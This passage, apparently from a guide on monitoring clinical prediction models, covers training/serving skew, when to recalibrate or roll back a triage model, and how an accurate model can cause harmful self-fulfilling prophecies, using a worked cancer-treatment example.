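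The inputs need monitoring too. Training/serving skew happens when the live system computes an input differently from the software that prepared the training data, for example by cutting off long messages. The check for it is simple in principle. The team logs some live inputs, runs them through the training software and compares the two versions. Breck and colleagues call this perhaps the most important of their 28 tests and the least used.

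### When to recalibrate and when to roll back

A recalibration trigger compares the outcomes that have arrived with those the scores predicted. With corrected scores and a threshold of 0.05, model C leads to 2,000 callbacks, of which 460 should be urgent. If the scores are right, the standard deviation of that count is

√(Σ s_i(1 − s_i)) = 16.

The clinic could investigate whenever the count is below 412 or above 508, which is more than three standard deviations from the expected count. It should find the cause before correcting the scores, because recalibrating on recent labels is appropriate if patients have changed but would only hide the fault if a new form is deleting half of each message.

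Rolling back to the previous model is the right response when the new model itself is the problem. Breck and colleagues advise practising rollbacks in normal conditions, so that a team doesn't first discover during an emergency that the old model no longer loads. Rolling back won't help if the messages have changed, since the old model would receive the same ones. Somebody also has to be responsible for responding. At Uber, each model's alerts go to a designated team and to the owners of connected models.

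### Predictions that make themselves come true

Monitoring can also show good results while a model is doing harm. This problem arises when doctors use a prediction to choose a treatment and the treatment changes the predicted outcome. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed it in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025).

Suppose a hospital has always treated all 1,000 patients with a certain cancer. Of the 500 with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive for two years, and of the 500 with fast-growing tumours, 40% do. A model learns these figures exactly. The hospital then decides to spare patients the treatment, which is burdensome, if their predicted survival is below 50%. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore go untreated, and their two-year survival falls from 40% to 20%.

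| | Before the model | With the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours (predicted 70%) | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours (predicted 40%) | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths | 450 | 550 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The model has caused 100 deaths, and its AUROC has gone up because the patients it marked as likely to die now die more often. Its predictions therefore better separate the patients who die from those who survive. A team that monitored only discrimination would report an improvement.

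The change does show up in calibration, because patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive 20% of the time. But a team that followed its recalibration trigger without asking why survival had fallen would change the prediction to 20%. The model would then be perfectly calibrated in service, while the hospital went on withholding treatment and the extra deaths continued. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it goes into use has not changed the distribution of outcomes, so it has been of no use for the decision. Most monitoring plans nevertheless treat stable calibration as success.

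The clinic is partly protected because its label is a nurse's judgement of the message's content, which a callback doesn't change. If the label were "the patient went to hospital within a week", timely callbacks would prevent some admissions and make accurate scores look too high. Recalibrating on those outcomes would lower the scores of the patients the callbacks had helped most.

Comparing what happens to patients with and without a model shows whether it helps. During a staged release, a clinic can do this at little extra cost by choosing at random which patients' messages go to the new model, then comparing hospital admissions, waiting times and complaints between the two groups. Random assignment avoids the weakness of before-and-after comparisons, in which a change in staffing or season can look like an effect of the model. Serious outcomes are rare, so one clinic would probably need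 to pool its results with those of other clinics to learn anything about them.
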